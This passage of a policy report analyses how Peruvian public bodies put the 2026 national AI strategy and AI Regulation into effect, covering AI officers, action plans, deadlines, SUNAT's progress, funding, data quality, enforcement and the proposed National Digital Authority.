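Each public body must first name an AI officer and then prepare its AI action plan, so that someone is responsible for the plan from the start. According to Andina, the officer coordinates the strategy within the body, oversees its AI systems and ensures that they meet ethical and quality standards.

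The AI officer will have to share this work, because the AI Regulation already gives AI tasks to each body's officers for digital security, data governance and personal data. It also makes each body's digital government committee responsible for supervising strategic AI projects. In a small municipality, the same few people may end up doing all of these jobs.

The AI action plan must cover at least three years and include a diagnosis, objectives, indicators and prioritised projects. A useful diagnosis would list every AI system in use, including those that came with purchased software, because a body needs to know which systems it has before it can tell which are high-risk. Some bodies can start from their entries in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' 2025 catalogue of AI applications, *Catálogo de aplicaciones con inteligencia artificial en el Estado peruano*, which gives each system's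 purpose, start date and technology.

Public bodies seem free to choose their own indicators. That makes sense for organisations as different as a hospital network and a customs service, but it also lets them pick targets that are easy to meet. For example, the number of staff who attend an AI course will almost always go up, whether or not any service improves.

Each body must also align its institutional and sectoral plans with the ENIA's objectives. Peruvian public bodies base their budget requests on their operating plans, so a project that appears only in the AI action plan may never get funding. Bodies may take their budgets and capacities into account when aligning their plans, which gives poor municipalities the flexibility they need but could also give rich ministries an excuse to do too little.

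The last step is to share data, models and tools through the AI Peru Catalogue. If one ministry has built a good virtual assistant, a regional government could adapt it instead of paying for a new one. The Secretariat may have added the catalogue late in the drafting. León Pacheco (2025), in *IA en el Perú*, a report for the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, found no mention of specialised AI catalogues in the draft ENIA available in September 2025.

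Andina reports no deadline for any of these steps, so it is hard to say that a public body without an AI officer or an action plan is late.

### Duties under the AI Regulation

Article 28 of the AI Regulation issued by the PCM requires every public body to approve an institutional policy on the safe, responsible and ethical use of AI. The policy must include at least the regulation's principles, such as non-discrimination, privacy and human oversight.

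Public bodies that develop AI systems must also use the Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It covers areas such as who is responsible for a system and how the organisation assesses and reviews risks. Following it doesn't show that a particular model is accurate. The regulation defines a developer as someone who designs, programs or trains a system, so a body that buys a finished chatbot probably doesn't have to apply the standard.

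For high-risk systems, a person must supervise decisions that could significantly affect people in areas such as health, education, justice and access to basic services. The supervisor needs enough training not to be biased by the system's results, and the power to stop, correct or overrule it. Public bodies must also carry out an impact analysis beforehand. Under Article 25, users must know in advance what a high-risk system is for and what kinds of decision it can make. If those decisions affect human rights, the people concerned are entitled to an explanation they can understand.

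Other duties apply at every level of risk. Public bodies must audit the security of their AI systems before deployment and while they are in use, and they must include AI projects in their digital government plans. They must also publish the source code of publicly funded AI systems under a free or open licence, subject to the rules on public software and access to information.

The deadlines depend on the type of body. They run from the day after the regulation's publication on 9 September 2025, but most of the regulation took effect only on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's legal alert *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). National bodies therefore had less than eight months between that date and their deadline.

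| Type of public body | Deadline for Articles 25 and 28 to 30 |
|---|---|
| Executive, Congress, judiciary and autonomous constitutional bodies | About 10 September 2026 |
| EsSalud, regional governments, public universities, state-owned companies and certain other bodies | About 10 September 2027 |
| Municipalities of types A, B and C | About 10 September 2028 |
| Municipalities of types D, E, F and G | Optional, according to resources and capacity |

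Type G municipalities are exempt from having an AI policy, but the 2026 strategy applies to every public body, so on paper they still need an AI officer and a three-year plan. The Secretariat could resolve this inconsistency by requiring very little of municipalities that use no AI.

### How far SUNAT has got

The national customs and tax agency, SUNAT, is a good test because it is large, handles a great deal of data and, as part of the executive, was subject to the first deadline. It approved its AI policy by resolution on 30 July 2026, six weeks before that deadline (SUNAT, 2026). Acting on a proposal from a designated team, its digital government committee had agreed on 16 June that the agency should adopt a policy. The committee is now responsible for implementing and monitoring the policy and evaluating compliance.

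SUNAT has met the first duty in Article 28 and made a named group responsible for the results. The resolution doesn't show whether the agency uses ISO/IEC 42001 or has set up human oversight for any high-risk systems.

There is less evidence that SUNAT has acted on the 2026 strategy. Its resolution cites the AI Regulation but not the ENIA, which was already three months old. It also does not mention an AI officer, a diagnosis or an action plan. SUNAT may have covered these in the annexed policy or a separate document. The committee could do much of the planning but cannot serve as the AI officer, so SUNAT would still have to appoint one before writing its plan.

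Customs inspections show what the remaining steps could involve. The Secretariat's 2021 survey lists assessing customs risks, which is SUNAT's work, as one reported use of AI. The diagnosis would record what data such a system uses and how it selects shipments. SUNAT would then have to decide whether the system is high-risk, and can ask the Secretariat for an opinion. Article 24 does not list customs by name, but it has a general clause for threats to fundamental rights.

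If SUNAT made improving this system a priority project, it would include the project in its institutional plan and budget. A good indicator would be the share of selected shipments in which inspectors find a violation, compared with the share in a random sample. Sharing the project through the AI Peru Catalogue would be riskier, because smugglers could learn from the details of a selection model, but SUNAT could still share general tools or documentation.

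The state pension office, ONP, has a 2026 AI policy that binds all its staff and includes an AI management system of the kind ISO/IEC 42001 describes, according to Uniandes' *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy of the Pension Standardisation Office*. Uniandes, a Colombian university that records AI policies in the region, classifies the policy as covering the use and monitoring of AI but not accountability and evaluation. ONP therefore appears to have a more developed management framework than SUNAT, while SUNAT's resolution is clearer about who checks compliance. Neither policy is evidence that the agency has an AI action plan.

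### The missing guidelines

The PCM had 90 working days to approve guidelines on the AI officer's profile and functions, and on how the officer and the technical team should coordinate. The period ran from the resolution's publication on 1 May and, allowing for public holidays, ended in mid-September 2026.

There is no public sign that the PCM issued them. It may still have done so, since a technical resolution about a new post is unlikely to make the news. There is also no published count of the bodies that have named an AI officer or completed a plan, so the number could be anywhere from none to dozens.

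The AI Regulation also gave the Secretariat 180 working days, or until about early June 2026, to approve ethical guidelines for AI. SUNAT's resolution at the end of July approves a policy on ethical use but cites no such guidelines, which weakly suggests that they were late too.

A public body can't properly start its plan until it appoints an AI officer, so any delay in the guidelines on these officers matters. A body that appoints someone now may have to replace that person if the guidelines require different qualifications. A provisional appointment would be sensible because it would let the officer begin the diagnosis, which the body needs anyway to comply with the AI Regulation.

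### Money

Public bodies must pay for their duties under the AI Regulation from their existing budgets. It is unclear whether the resolution approving the 2026 strategy has a similar clause, but official accounts of it mention no new money. Bedoya Ramos (2026), in *Gobierno publica Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad*, reported in November that the bodies involved in the PCM's latest digital strategy, on cybersecurity, must fund it themselves. A specialist quoted in the article called for a dedicated item in future budgets.

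Some of the AI duties cost little. A body can make an existing employee its AI officer, and a few staff can write a policy in a few weeks. Regular security audits, impact analyses and trained human supervisors cost much more. Without extra money, bodies will probably do the paperwork first. They will also have a reason to avoid classifying systems as high-risk, because that classification triggers the most expensive duties.

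The government's answer is to proceed gradually and share resources. The strategy takes each body's capacity into account, and the AI Regulation requires the Secretariat to give training and technical help to bodies that ask. The Secretariat has no extra money for this either, so it could struggle if hundreds of bodies asked at once.

Foreign help may fill part of the gap. In September 2026, Prime Minister Luis Galarreta and the US ambassador, Bernie Navarro, signed a three-year memorandum on AI that the Secretariat will coordinate for Peru, according to *Estados Unidos y Perú acuerdan cooperación en IA* (2026) in the business newspaper Gestión. The agreement could bring in expertise, but such memorandums don't usually commit either side to spending money.

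### Data quality

León Pacheco argues that the AI Regulation is based on the assumption that public bodies can develop and use AI, even though many of them lack reliable data. Most of the evidence comes from the government. In its draft data governance strategy, the Secretariat gave the state an average score of 1.88 out of 5 for data management, on a scale that starts at 1. Scores for data quality programmes were consistently low because public bodies had no formal programmes, common standards or audits.

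In the Secretariat's 2025 survey of digital assets, only 11% of ministries (about two) had a data governance officer. If ministries were this slow to fill a similar post, requiring them to name AI officers may not achieve much on its own.

By the end of July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not created an account on the national open data platform. León Pacheco adds that the PCM, whose Secretariat oversees data governance, had published no datasets there.

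Progress on the Digital Transformation Policy was also poor. León Pacheco checked seven of its data indicators for 2024 and found that the government had met one target, missed three and reported no result for the other three. It exceeded the target for automated updating, which covered 22.46% of datasets against a target of 7%. However, only 11.9% of public bodies published data automatically, against a target of 30%. Evidently, a minority of well-equipped bodies had made progress while most had not started.

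León Pacheco's report objects that most of the files on the platform are spreadsheets or CSV files, a simple table format, and that few are in JSON or XML. This criticism is less convincing, since software can read CSV files easily. Inconsistent descriptions of the data, which the report also mentions, are a bigger problem for AI, because a developer who combines tables from two ministries needs to know whether their columns measure the same thing.

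The government has responded with the separate data governance strategy, which the PCM approved after León Pacheco wrote. The draft proposed quality standards, audits, compulsory publication of high-value data, and a framework law on open data with penalties for non-compliance. Only Congress can pass that law. The approval should at least help with two of the three indicators that had no results, because their programmes were on hold until the strategy was approved.

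### Enforcement

The AI Regulation gives the Secretariat no power to fine a public body. Under Article 34, if officials fail to implement the regulation, the Secretariat reports them to the Comptroller General, who can then take action. León Pacheco considers this inadequate for duties that demand technical skill, steady funding and good data. This criticism is fair because punishing an official won't repair a ministry's records. The threat may still work for simple tasks such as approving a policy, where the main obstacle is likely to be inattention.

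Article 34 may not work for enforcing the 2026 strategy. It covers failures to implement the AI Regulation, but a ministerial resolution sets the duties to name an AI officer and write an action plan. The Comptroller General can audit public bodies on other grounds, but the Secretariat would have a weaker basis for referring a ministry that had no plan.

Anyone can report a prohibited use of AI or a breach of a developer's duties through the PCM's online AI channel. People who believe an AI system has harmed them can complain to bodies such as Indecopi or the data protection authority. Both routes depend on people knowing that AI was involved, so the duty to inform users is important.

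The Secretariat's March report to Congress doesn't have to list the bodies that have AI officers or plans, and the regulation sets no penalty for a late report. Legislators could ask for that list. They may first have to decide who receives the report, because the regulation names the science committee of a single-chamber Congress, and Peru has had two chambers since July 2026.

### The proposed National Digital Authority

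The Secretariat may lose some or all of this work to the National Digital Authority that President Fujimori announced on the day she took office. According to TeleSemana's *Keiko Fujimori asumió en Perú y propuso crear una Autoridad Nacional Digital* (2026), the Authority would give every citizen a digital identity, bring AI into state processes and remove duplicate functions from the public administration. Much of this overlaps with the Secretariat's work.

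As of early December 2026, the authority appears to be only a proposal, with no known law or decree creating it. In August, the government asked Congress for power to legislate by decree for 120 days on subjects including state modernisation (Gestión, *Facultades legislativas*, 2026). Montezuma (2026) wrote in *Tablero digital 2026* that the request also covered digital governance.

Congress granted only 27 of the 66 legislative powers the government requested, according to RPP Noticias' *Galarreta cuestionó actitud de parlamentarios por facultades Gobierno prepara decretos legislativos* (2026). The resulting Law 32743 gives the government 90 days to legislate on public safety and El Niño, as reported in Gestión's *Oficializan facultades legislativas al Ejecutivo en seguridad ciudadana y fenómeno El Niño* (2026). The law seems to leave out digital governance, so the government probably can't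 use it to create the authority.

Galarreta plans to use emergency decrees to cover the excluded subjects, according to La Razón's *Ejecutivo emitirá Decretos de Urgencia para completar las facultades solicitadas* (2026). Peru's constitution normally limits such decrees to economic and financial matters, so opponents could challenge one that reorganised digital government. The government created the National Digital Transformation System by emergency decree in 2020, but Congress was dissolved at the time and the executive had broader powers. An ordinary bill would take longer but would be less open to challenge, and it could also amend the AI Law to transfer the Secretariat's role.

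A law could merge the Secretariat into the new authority, which would then take over the AI guidelines, the supervision of public bodies and the March report. Or the authority could handle only digital identity and official paperwork and leave AI to the Secretariat. Peru would then have two central digital offices, which would be hard to reconcile with the aim of removing duplication.

Either way, public bodies would keep their current duties unless the government also changed the AI Regulation or the ENIA. The more immediate risk is that officials put off appointments and plans until they know who will supervise them. They have no legal reason to wait, and for national bodies the AI Regulation's deadline has already passed.
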